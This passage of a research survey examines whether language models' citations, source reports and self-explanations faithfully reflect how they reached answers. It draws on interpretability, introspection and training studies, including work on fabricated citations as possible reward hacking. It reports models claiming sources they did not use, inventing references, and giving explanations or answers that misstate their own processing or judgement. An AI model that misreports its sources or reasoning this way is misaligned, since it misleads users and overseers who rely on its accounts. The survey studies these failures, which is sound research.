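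Changing one concept at a time makes it easier to identify a cause, but it can produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to their own data, it produced a description of a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Their own pairs avoid this because both descriptions come from the dataset, but two features may change together. In the income example, we can't tell whether race or marital status changed Claude's answer.

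### Consistency and the process inside

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-Consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2024), Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of this kind, which compare a model's explanations with its other outputs, show whether the outputs are consistent but not whether the explanations describe the process inside the model.

Suppose a chatbot says that it judges cold remedies by the standards of Cochrane reviewers, and a reader who knows those standards can predict its answers very well. The chatbot may still have learned its verdicts from newspaper stories about the reviews and never apply the standards. Its explanation would then help the reader predict its answers but be wrong about how it reached them.

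Parcalabescu and Frank propose comparing how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. This assumes that the two should match if the explanation is faithful, but they needn't always match. A model could also draw on a patient's age when it writes the explanation and still misdescribe how age affected its answer.

One reply is that users mainly need to predict what a model will do. Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps with that prediction, because people value explanations for showing how a model will behave in similar cases. A doctor who wants to know whether the chatbot would answer differently for a younger patient doesn't need to know which of its internal values represent age.

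This reply works for the doctor and partly answers the general objection. Whether a model based its answer on a source depends on what it would have said in other circumstances, so correctly predicting its answers in those circumstances is evidence about the basis. But the predictions have to cover cases where the stated basis varies. For example, correct predictions about patients of different ages don't show whether the model relied on a medical journal.

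### From a patient's age to a body of research

An explanation such as "I weighed the patient's age" suits these tests because the age is in the question, so researchers can change it, and the explanation usually implies which way the answer should move. "I relied on studies" is less suitable because the studies aren't in the question, and a reader who doesn't know what they found can't use the explanation to predict the model's next answer.

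If the chatbot claims to rely on studies, a reader who knows what the studies found will predict that its answers agree with them. He will often be right, but he would be right just as often if the chatbot had learned the same conclusions from pharmacy blogs.

Mayne and colleagues describe a related difficulty in an example from Yanda Chen and colleagues' *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2024). A model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. To predict from this explanation whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader must also know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs.

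A version of the test for claims about research would keep the question the same and change the research:

1. Give the chatbot a health question and a review, and ask for an answer and what the answer is based on.
2. Reverse the review's findings.
3. Ask predictors whether the chatbot's answer will now change, first without the stated basis and then with it.
4. Give the chatbot the reversed review and see whether its answer changes.

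Suppose 100 questions give these invented results:

| Stated basis | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| "I based this on the review" | 65 | 10 |
| "I already knew this" | 5 | 20 |

Someone who knows only that most answers change will guess "changes" every time and be right in 70 of the 100 cases. Someone who relies on the stated basis will be right in 65 + 20 = 85. The gain is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 50%. If the chatbot had credited the review in all 100 answers, the gain would have been zero.

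Llama-3.1-8B's citations in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues would not have helped anyone predict which claims came from the documents, because the best guess was that every claim did, whether or not it had a citation.

Like the other experiments that edit documents, this version can't rule out that memory produced the original answer.

The test is harder to run for answers from memory, because nobody can reverse the results of trials that a model has already trained on. Researchers could instead ask about claims on which popular belief and research disagree, and check whether answers the chatbot calls "based on research" agree with the research more often than its other answers do. If so, the phrase would help readers judge which answers agree with the evidence, wherever the model learned them.

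## Looking inside the model while it answers and explains

The tests described so far use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they can't show which source produced an answer when a review and the model's memory agree. They also reveal little about why a model writes "I based this on the review". Researchers with a model's weights can investigate both questions by examining the numbers the model computes as it writes.

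### Three tools

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer turns the token into a new list of numbers, called *activations*.

*Tracing* starts from *features*, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers work out which features affect one another and the output, then check the result by altering a feature. In Anthropic's study of rhyme, Claude had planned to end a line with "rabbit". When the researchers subtracted that concept, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead, and when they added the concept "green", it ended the line with "green".

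In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the document supplied. They then copy the activations at one place in the model from the first run into the second. If the second run's output moves towards the first's, something at that place affects the output.

Researchers can also edit the *cache*, the store through which later words draw on earlier ones. For every token and layer, the model keeps two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. A new token produces a third list, a query q. The model compares the query with every stored key and takes in the stored values in proportion to how well their keys match:

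share of token s = exp(q · k_s / √d) / Σ_r exp(q · k_r / √d)

what the new token takes in = Σ_s (share of token s) × v_s

Here d is the length of a key, and the sums run over the tokens so far. The model computes a token's keys and values from that token and everything before it. The cached keys and values for the word "Paris" are therefore different after a document about France than after a sentence about snow, and nobody could see that difference by reading the conversation.

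### Carrying the one

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One path estimated that the sum was in the nineties, and the other found that its last digit was 5, which was enough to give 95. However, the model said that it had carried the one.

Anthropic suggests that the model had to develop its own internal way of doing sums, separately from learning to explain them. The explanation would do well in a prediction test, because the method the model describes and the one it uses give the same answer whenever they work. Only looking inside the model could therefore show that the explanation was wrong about the process.

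Tracing can also support a model's explanation of its answer. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the researchers found features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. Tracing also showed Claude working backwards from a hinted answer.

Finding a step in the model's computation is stronger evidence than failing to find one, because the method captured only a fraction of that computation even on short prompts. Some of what it showed may also have come from the method itself rather than the model. In March 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, and an answer based on a retrieved review involves thousands of words.

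### How a model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching in *How Do LLMs Cite?* to study the narrower question of what makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attach a citation. They gave the model a one-sentence document, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and asked for Uganda's capital. They told it to add "[1]" if it used the document, and to answer without a citation if the document was irrelevant. In a second run, they used an irrelevant sentence of the same form.

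After the answer, the model chooses between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop. The researchers measured how strongly it preferred the bracket, and scored each patch by how much of the difference between the two runs it restored:

score = (preference after the patch − preference with the irrelevant document) / (preference with the supporting document − preference with the irrelevant document)

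A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the preference for a citation scores 1.

The decision builds up in stages. In the lowest layer, the model adds information to the name "Uganda" where it appears in the document. When the name appears again in the question, the model marks it as a match. Although the question has the same words in both runs, patching the activations at "Uganda" in the question alone was enough to restore or break the citation.

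Many components in layers 10 to 20 then make smaller contributions. Corrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single component typically brought back only 10% to 30% of it. Apparently, several conditions have to hold before the model cites. Later layers combine the results and make either the bracket or the full stop more likely.

If a citation reflected the model's use of the document, it should depend heavily on the model's state as the model writes "Kampala". Van Dort and Heuss found that this state was not among the factors that most affected the citation. They conclude that a separate process, based largely on matching names, can produce the citation alongside the answer.

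Their attempts to control the behaviour give this some support, because they changed the model's citations much more than its answers. Strengthening the components by 20% restored more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on its answers. Weakening a set of components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy.

But the separation is probably incomplete. On harder questions with several documents, strengthening the same components also raised the share of right answers from 55% to 64%. The researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they couldn't check how much the two processes overlap.

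The reliance on names is also hard to interpret. A model that really uses a document has to find the sentence about Uganda, and matching the name is an obvious way to do so. The irrelevant documents in this experiment were about other subjects, so a matching name and a useful document always came together. Testing a document that names Uganda but doesn't mention its capital would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the useful information.

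Even so, name matching would explain why Llama-3.1-8B's citations were such a poor guide to where it got its answers in the experiment with edited dates. The edited passages still named the right film, so the model could cite them for that match whether or not it took the date from them.

### Asking the model afterwards

Instead of relying on a citation, a user can ask the chatbot whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. The reply is called a *source report*. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) investigated how models produce these reports.

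They tested two OLMo models and two Qwen3 models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on a pool of 155 facts. Each model read a one-sentence document and answered a question. It then had to name its source, with "context" for the document or "knowledge" for its own knowledge. The instructions told it to use a relevant document even if the document contradicted what it knew. For the capital of France, the expected results were:

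| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | context |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | context |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | knowledge |

The researchers considered three ways in which a model might arrive at its report:

1. It rereads the document to see whether the answer is there.
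2. It checks whether the answer agrees with what it knows.
3. It reads something that it stored while answering.

To test whether the model rereads the document when asked about its source, the researchers changed the document after the model had answered but before they asked. For example, if the model had read that the capital was Tokyo and answered "Tokyo", they deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with the sentence about Canada, leaving the stored question and answer unchanged. In the reverse test, the model answered "Paris" from memory, and the researchers then gave it a document that said "Paris".

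No report changed in any of the four models. The models could quote the replacement document, but their reports didn't depend on it.

The researchers then took two runs in which the model had answered "Paris", one with the document about France and one with the sentence about snow. They copied the stored keys and values of the question and answer from one run into the other, without changing the document. The model's report now matched the run that the keys and values came from, so a model given only the sentence about snow said that its answer came from the document. This happened in 100% of cases for all four models, and in 97.2% to 100% of cases when the documents were paragraphs from Wikipedia. Copying from a run with the same kind of document changed nothing.

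The text of the conversation, including the document and the answer, was the same before and after the copying, but the model's reports differed. Neither rereading the document nor checking the answer against memory can fully explain that difference. The report must depend on something the model stored while it processed the question and answer. The result also weakens the argument that a model explaining itself has only the text of the conversation to go on.

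With the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues narrowed down what the reports depend on. They calculated the average difference d between the stored values after supporting documents and after irrelevant ones, and then added or subtracted a multiple of it:

V′ = V ± αd

They calculated d from some kinds of fact, such as capital cities, and tested it on others. With α set to 3, the change reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports, depending on the model and the kind of document. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1% of them.

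They also copied everything in the stored state from one run to another except the part along such directions, which they held fixed. This cut the share of reversed reports from 100% to 1.1% for OLMo and to zero for Qwen. Copying only that part reversed 97.9% of reports for OLMo and 100% for Qwen. Nearly the whole effect therefore depends on a small part of what the model stores.

### A source used, or a source available

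These experiments show that the process of answering affects the report, but not that the report is accurate. The copied state made models give false accounts of their own runs. The researchers also kept only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and report before they intervened. Under most conditions 92% to 100% of runs qualified, but these percentages don't measure how accurate the reports were, because there was no independent evidence of which source the model had used.

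When the document says the capital of France is Paris, the models could answer from either the document or memory, because they already know this. The researchers expected a report of "context", but the model may have answered from memory and merely stored the fact that a relevant document was there. The stored state could then accurately reflect which sources were available, but not which one the model used.

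To separate the two, we need runs in which a relevant document is present but the model doesn't use it. The researchers created some by warning the model that the document might be wrong. After this warning, a model given the false document about Tokyo could answer "Paris" and report "knowledge". All the answers and reports were as expected for 77.9% of facts with Qwen3-8B and 48.4% with OLMo-3-7B.

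The same document led to different reports, which is mildly encouraging, but the instructions and the answers differed too. A model that answers "Paris" when the document says "Tokyo" can report correctly, from the mismatch alone, that the document wasn't its source. Afendulev and colleagues accept that this comparison doesn't settle the question.

Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the stored values while the model was answering. The researchers told the models to use the document about Tokyo, but pushed the stored values towards the pattern for irrelevant documents. OLMo switched to its remembered answer in 71% of cases and Qwen in 51%. When the researchers told the models to prefer memory and pushed the values the other way, OLMo switched to the document's answer in 85% of cases and Qwen in 73%. Random changes switched 24% of OLMo's answers to the document's version, but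 no more than 4.1% of answers in the other tests.

The part of the stored state that affects the report can therefore also affect the choice of source. But a signal that a relevant document is present could have both effects, making the model more likely to use the document and to credit it afterwards.

### Citations and source reports may work differently

One study suggests that a citation can come from a process separate from the one that produces the answer, while the other suggests that a model's report of its source depends on the answering process. Both may be right, because the tasks differ. A model writing an inline citation has to choose between a bracket and a full stop as soon as it finishes the answer. When a separate question asks about its source, the model has to choose between two named sources and can draw on everything it has stored up to that point. The same chatbot might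 add "[1]" because the names match and then, when asked, say that it already knew the answer. The two studies used different models, and nobody has yet tested both tasks on the same one.

The two processes may also share a step, in which the model notes, as it reads the question, that the document is about the right subject. That would explain two results. In three of the four models, when the visible text was the same, copying only the stored state of the question changed 75% to 100% of the source reports, while copying only the stored state of the answer changed at most 3%. Van Dort and Heuss also found that the mark that affects citations is in the question, at the repeated name.

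This would favour the view that source reports reflect availability, but it isn't decisive. Afendulev and colleagues count the last tokens before the answer as part of the question, and the model chooses its first word at those tokens. Traces of that choice could be stored there too.

The stored state depends on the document having been in the context. Some products may remove retrieved pages between messages and recompute the cache without them. A chatbot in such a product would probably credit its own knowledge for an answer it had taken from a page.

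### Self-access or good guessing

A chatbot's reports about the basis for its answers bear on a wider dispute about whether language models can introspect. When such a report is accurate, the model might have access to its own internal states, or it might be guessing well from information that anyone could use.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the best-known evidence that a model can access its own internal states. Lindsey recorded Claude's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted those on ordinary text, and added the difference to Claude's activations while it was processing something else. Lindsey had told Claude in the prompt that a researcher might inject "thoughts". At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Opus 4.1 could report the injection before writing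 anything that would have revealed the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the question of stated bases. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. But if Lindsey also added the "bread" pattern to the activations from before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its account of its intention depended on its earlier internal state, so altering that state led it to claim a word it hadn't chosen. The copied caches had much the same effect on source reports.

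Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes, as Comșa and Shanahan do, but adds two conditions:

- The causal influence doesn't pass through the model's own visible output.
- The model represents the state *as* its own state, rather than just putting it into words.

The cache experiments show a causal link that bypasses the visible text, but they don't establish accuracy or the last condition. Lindsey doesn't directly demonstrate the last condition either, and adds that introspection still usually fails.

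Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass the injection test just by noticing something unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had done well at telling injected trials from normal ones, but they often labelled the obsession trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, both models failed to separate the two kinds of interference. The researchers couldn't run this test on Lindsey's Claude models, so the explanation is possible for Claude but untested.

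Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study in which models had to predict, from examples, how strongly they held to their own knowledge or to a contradictory claim in the context, choosing among three categories. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the strength of its own knowledge and 54% of the time about the strength of the claim. A simple classifier scored 50% and 55%, though it was given only two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", and had no access to the model's processing of the conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on how common the names are, since models tend to remember facts about common subjects better.

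A chatbot could make the same kind of guess about its sources. It might say "I already knew this" about Paris and "I got this from the document" about an obscure village, and usually be right. Gemini could also have been guessing when it judged a model's temperature setting in the experiment with elephants. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes work by Song and colleagues in which a different model, given the same prompt and text, judged the setting just as accurately as the model that wrote the text. A model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was.

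The copied caches show that source reports in that experiment don't come from rereading the text. But an outside reader who saw the document and the question could have predicted nearly every report. A stricter test would use cases where a model sometimes follows a document and sometimes ignores it, and compare its reports with guesses by another model that has read the same conversation.

### When the information is there but the report is wrong

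A model may also contain information about its processing without reporting it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their reports scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier given the same activations detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it expressed less confidence in that answer after a real change.

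These models had at most 15 billion weights. Results of this kind also depend heavily on where in the model researchers make the change. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered inside the model. It was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change in the lowest layer, but only 37.7% at layer 6. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

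Even the higher score may be weak evidence of introspection in general. A simple classifier could locate the altered sentence 37.2% of the time in an untrained network with random weights. The alteration evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, but the reason for an answer about zinc may not leave one as obvious.

An accurate report can also depend on something other than what it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report internal values, such as the activity of a single neuron. The reports matched the natural values well, but when the researchers replaced a value during the run, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for values in the later layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from something correlated with it, which the paper calls *causal bypass*.

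Training on replaced values corrected most of this. The improvement didn't extend to neurons or layers left out of the training, so a model that reports one part of its processing correctly may still be unable to report another.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a sign that a report and the behaviour it describes have the same cause. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for invented characters, each with hidden preferences such as how much noise or price mattered, but did not train it to describe those preferences. At one point in training, its choices matched the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions matched its choices poorly (0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

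The researchers then built 32 pairs of models from these two stages and measured which internal components mattered for choosing and which for describing. The average similarity between the two sets was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. When the researchers switched on only the components that mattered most for one task, the accurate reporters recovered more of the other task than the inaccurate ones did.

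In principle, a similar comparison could test whether a chatbot's statement that it used a document depends on the same components of the model as its actual use of the document. So far, the method can distinguish groups of models, but it cannot be used to assess a single model because the groups' scores overlap. It has also worked only on simple, artificial preferences.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have privileged access to their own states for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably. In the study of preferences, some models that reported accurately had low similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which describes its behaviour accurately but through a process unconnected to that behaviour. A chatbot that says out of habit that its answer came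 from its documents would fit this description whenever it had used them.

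## Changing the prompt or the training: why unused sources are claimed and whether this can be reduced

A chatbot might claim a source it didn't use for at least three reasons. It might be imitating the human-written text it learned from, where claims about health often come with "studies show". Its training might have rewarded answers that look supported, whether or not it used the sources. Or it might be obeying a user or developer who asked for sources.

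These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | When the claims should appear | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Wherever people would write them, even before post-training | Training on different texts |
| Reward | More often after training on ratings | Checking sources before rewarding an answer |
| Obedience | When someone asks for sources, in models that follow instructions | Not asking, or accepting "I have none" |

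More than one of these explanations can apply at once. If developers train a model on example answers that include references, the model may learn both to imitate those answers and to supply references on request.

### Asking for citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, investigated whether reward leads models to claim sources they didn't use. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the goal is a sourced answer, and the stand-in is one that looks sourced. Naboulsi counted invented references, the clearest case of an unused source, so the study doesn't show how often models cite real papers they didn't use.

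Naboulsi published the predictions and analysis plan before running any model. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third have well-known sources, a third have obscure ones, and a third are built around works that don't exist.

The study used twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They belong to three families, two built on Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2. Each family has a base model, a version trained on example answers, a version trained further on preferences between answers, and the final release. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers:

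- the question alone;
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations;
- the question with a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation;
- the question with a request for a thorough answer of several paragraphs, which didn't mention sources.

The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation:

| Checkpoints | Question alone | Citations requested | Change (points) |
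|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The effect of the request therefore differed between the two groups by 39.5 + 8.3 = 47.8 percentage points in a statistical model that adjusts for the questions and checkpoints, and by about 43 points in the raw percentages. The result held in all three subjects.

The base models invented fewer citations because they mostly ignored the request and cited nothing, not because they were careful. Across all four prompts, the OLMo base model included a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final release. One of the three checkpoints Naboulsi added later, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved much like a post-trained model. It invented citations in 47.8% of its answers to the plain question and in 71.7% when the prompt requested citations, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. With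 all fifteen checkpoints included, the difference between base and post-trained models was 41.5 percentage points.

A request for citations might also lead to longer answers, which have more room for invented citations. The fourth prompt tested this. Post-trained models invented citations in about 45% of the long answers, compared with 74% of answers when the prompt requested citations, so length explains only part of the rise.

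The number of citations explains more of the difference between the groups. An answer counts as fabricated if even one of its citations is invented. If each citation has a 40% chance of being invented, independently of the others, an answer with two citations has a 64% chance of counting as fabricated (1 − 0.6²). When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the fifteen-checkpoint data, the odds ratio between the groups fell from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference.

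The measurements have errors. A program looked up each citation in databases of papers and court cases, and an AI judge with web access reviewed the ones it couldn't confirm. Naboulsi then labelled a sample of 150 citations by hand. The judge was right about 48 of the 60 it had marked as invented. The program was right about only 12 of the 20 it had marked as real, so Naboulsi had the judge re-examine 6,852 citations the program had marked as real. Without that correction, the difference between the groups is 33.5 points instead of 47.8.

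The judge also classified citations inconsistently over the study, marking 37% of the first 16,500 as invented and 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. Only Naboulsi labelled the sample, so those labels have no independent check either. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, but errors would have to differ greatly between prompts to produce a gap this large.

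### Weighing the three explanations

Obedience explains the jump well. Post-trained models do what users ask, and a model that must give two citations but can't recall two has to invent some. The third prompt supports this. When Naboulsi told the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. It is less clear whether obedience explains the 34% rate for the plain question. That question didn't explicitly request citations, but it was about particular cases and papers, so naming one was a natural way to answer.

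Imitation of ordinary web text explains the habit less well, since three of the four base models seldom cited anything. However, post-training begins with another kind of imitation, in which the model learns from example answers, and most of the rise in invented citations came at that stage. Compared with the base models, the odds of an invented citation were about 10 times as high after training on examples and 17 times as high after later training on preferences, with no further rise in the final release. Reward could still have played an indirect part at the example stage if people chose the example answers because they looked well supported.

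Naboulsi predicted that if models were hacking a reward, post-training would raise fabrication most on questions with obscure sources. These questions have a real source that the model probably can't recall, so the incentive to invent one should be strongest.

The prediction failed. The rate on those questions rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases, but it rose about as steeply on questions with well-known sources. The twelve checkpoints gave only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen checkpoints the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

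This is evidence against the idea that models invent sources mainly when they can't find real ones. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that training rewards lead models to invent sources. If a rater never checks whether sources exist, an invented citation earns the same reward on every question, and the model may learn a general habit of citing.

Naboulsi also showed that a careless reward would encourage the behaviour. A simple scoring model, based only on surface features such as the number and format of citations, scored the final OLMo release above the base model in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that fell to 52%, close to chance, so the model was rewarding the number of citations. But nobody has shown that the real training reward worked this way.

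Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". To settle the question, someone would have to train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one copy's reward includes a check that the sources exist.

### A right judgement and a misleading answer

A model may give a misleading account of its sources even when it can assess them correctly. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading systems whether anyone had already studied a research question. The 40 questions came from papers newly accepted by a conference on language models. The papers appeared after the systems' training, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results. As far as reviewers and searches could tell, all 40 questions were open.

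Each system answered in two separate sessions. In the first, it replied to an ordinary request from a researcher. In the second, it received the papers it had found for that reply and had to answer yes or no. Two AI models then labelled whether the first answer plainly said that the question was open.

| System | Judged the question open | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
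| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |

One researcher asked whether a model could predict what personal information someone would share from a few of their past decisions. Sol replied, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." When it had to choose between yes and no, it said no and put the probability that an earlier study existed at 30%. The paper it had cited covered different privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

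If Astra hadn't been able to tell that the questions were open, its yes-or-no answers should have been wrong too. The model and the papers were the same in both sessions, so the fault lies in how Astra reports its judgement in an ordinary answer. The systems scored between 89% and 99% on a separate set that included questions with published answers, so they weren't simply saying no to everything. When Zyskind supplied the paper that answered a question, they plainly reported in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers that someone had studied it.

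A hedged answer can be useful, since researchers want to hear about closely related work, but these answers often exaggerated how close the work was. In ordinary answers to the 40 questions, the systems made 43 claims that a cited paper answered all or nearly all of the question, and 34 were wrong. When the systems checked the same papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

The closest paper did influence the answers. On a different set of open questions, Zyskind replaced it with one that shared only the topic, and the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. The drop was 47 percentage points if the system didn't remember the original paper, but only 14 if it did. Citing such a paper is misleading because it doesn't support the answer, but the citation isn't post-rationalised, because the paper did influence the answer.

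More capable models may not fix this. Across 22 models given identical papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgements and their ordinary answers.

Zyskind reduced the gap by building the answer from separate steps. The answer follows a template that starts with the model's yes-or-no judgement, then covers what the closest paper leaves unanswered, based on the model's check of that paper, and lists the other papers as related work. This raised Astra's rate of plain reporting from 8% to 95%. Much of the gain is automatic, because the template copies the judgement into the answer, including any mistake in it.

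Milder changes had mixed results. When Zyskind asked the six systems to state their judgement first, plain reporting rose only from 52% to 63%, because the systems then described earlier work in a way that still made the question sound partly answered. Rewording the request worked better. When the researcher asked which published studies had addressed the question and what they had found, Astra's rate of plain reporting rose from 3% to 80% on 30 other open questions.

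AI models produced the labels in this study, and most of the questions concern machine learning. A similar method might still help with stated bases. A system could ask the model separately what each source found and whether its answer relied on that source, then write the citation from the replies. This would work only if the reply about reliance were accurate, which the experiments on source reports haven't established.

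### Requiring a quotation

Developers can also require the model to quote its source for every claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested this with a prompt and no further training. They gave fourteen models 222 artificial clinical questions and relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The prompt required the models to follow each clinical claim with words copied exactly from a guideline. A program checked the copying, allowing for small differences in formatting, and an AI judge decided whether the quotations supported the whole claim.

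| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% |

Most of the models could copy accurately, so the rule worked against invented quotations. It did much less to make models choose quotations that covered everything they claimed. Nearly all of Opus 5's remaining claims had partial support. A reader who sees a real quotation about a drug might assume it also covers the dose given in the previous sentence.

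Zhang and colleagues then looked for better quotations in the guideline sections each model had received. This raised the share of Opus 5's claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%, because the model had received supporting evidence that it hadn't quoted.

The search found 316 supporting quotations after Opus 5 had written its claims, and they passed the test as well as the model's own quotations did. A quotation chosen afterwards can therefore pass whether or not its words influenced the claim. This may not matter to a clinician who only wants to check a dose, but one who wants to know whether the model relied on the guideline still can't tell from the quotation.

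### Rewarding a model for naming what mattered

The search agents described earlier received rewards mainly for correct answers, and their citations didn't noticeably improve. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded the explanation instead. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The researchers insert a word or an opinion into the question, and the model answers again.
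3. The model explains its second answer.
4. The explanation earns a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer, or leaves out one that didn't. Otherwise it earns 0.

In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the researchers write that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might answer that Jordan wants to take the credit, and its explanation should then mention the secrecy.

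Half of the insertions in the training data changed the answer and half didn't, so a model that always or never mentioned them would earn only half the rewards. The researchers measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A score of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, much like the tracking measure introduced earlier.

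They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on two datasets, then tested them on new questions from those datasets and on two datasets they hadn't trained on:

| Insertion | Model | Familiar datasets: before → after | New datasets: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Someone's opinion | Llama | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
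| Someone's opinion | Qwen | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

Training on opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" carried over to new datasets, especially for Qwen, while training on random words hardly did. The opinions come from a short list of templates, which may make them easier to recognise in unfamiliar questions.

Models trained on one kind of insertion mostly failed to report the other. Llama gained the most on the familiar datasets, where its score on one kind rose to 0.178 after training on the other. The paper's text attributes this score to a model trained on random words and tested on opinions, but its results table lists it for the reverse. On the same datasets, training Qwen on either kind hardly changed its score on the other. A model trained to report a teacher's influence may therefore fail to report other influences.

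Some of the improvement may not reflect better reporting. Cheah and colleagues determined before training which insertions mattered and didn't update those labels afterward, although training could have changed the model's answers. The explanations also became shorter, particularly when they didn't mention the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to name an irrelevant factor, but they also give the reader less information.

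Teaching a model to detect an influence wasn't enough to make it report one. The researchers also trained versions of the model to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. These versions got better at this on familiar kinds of question, but their ordinary explanations still didn't mention the influences.

A developer could apply the same reward to documents by reversing a review's findings and rewarding the chatbot for crediting the review only if the reversal changed its answer. This would require several runs for each training example, and the results for random words suggest that the training would need to cover many kinds of source.

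### Training on experiments inside the model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their training signal from experiments on a model's internal workings. They first used existing methods to answer three kinds of question about Llama-3.1-8B:

- What kind of text activates a particular internal feature?
- How would the output change if someone replaced the activations at one place in the model?
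- How would the answer change if someone removed part of the prompt, such as a hint?

They then trained a copy of the model to give the same answers. The question about removing part of the prompt is the closest to the question of what an answer was based on.

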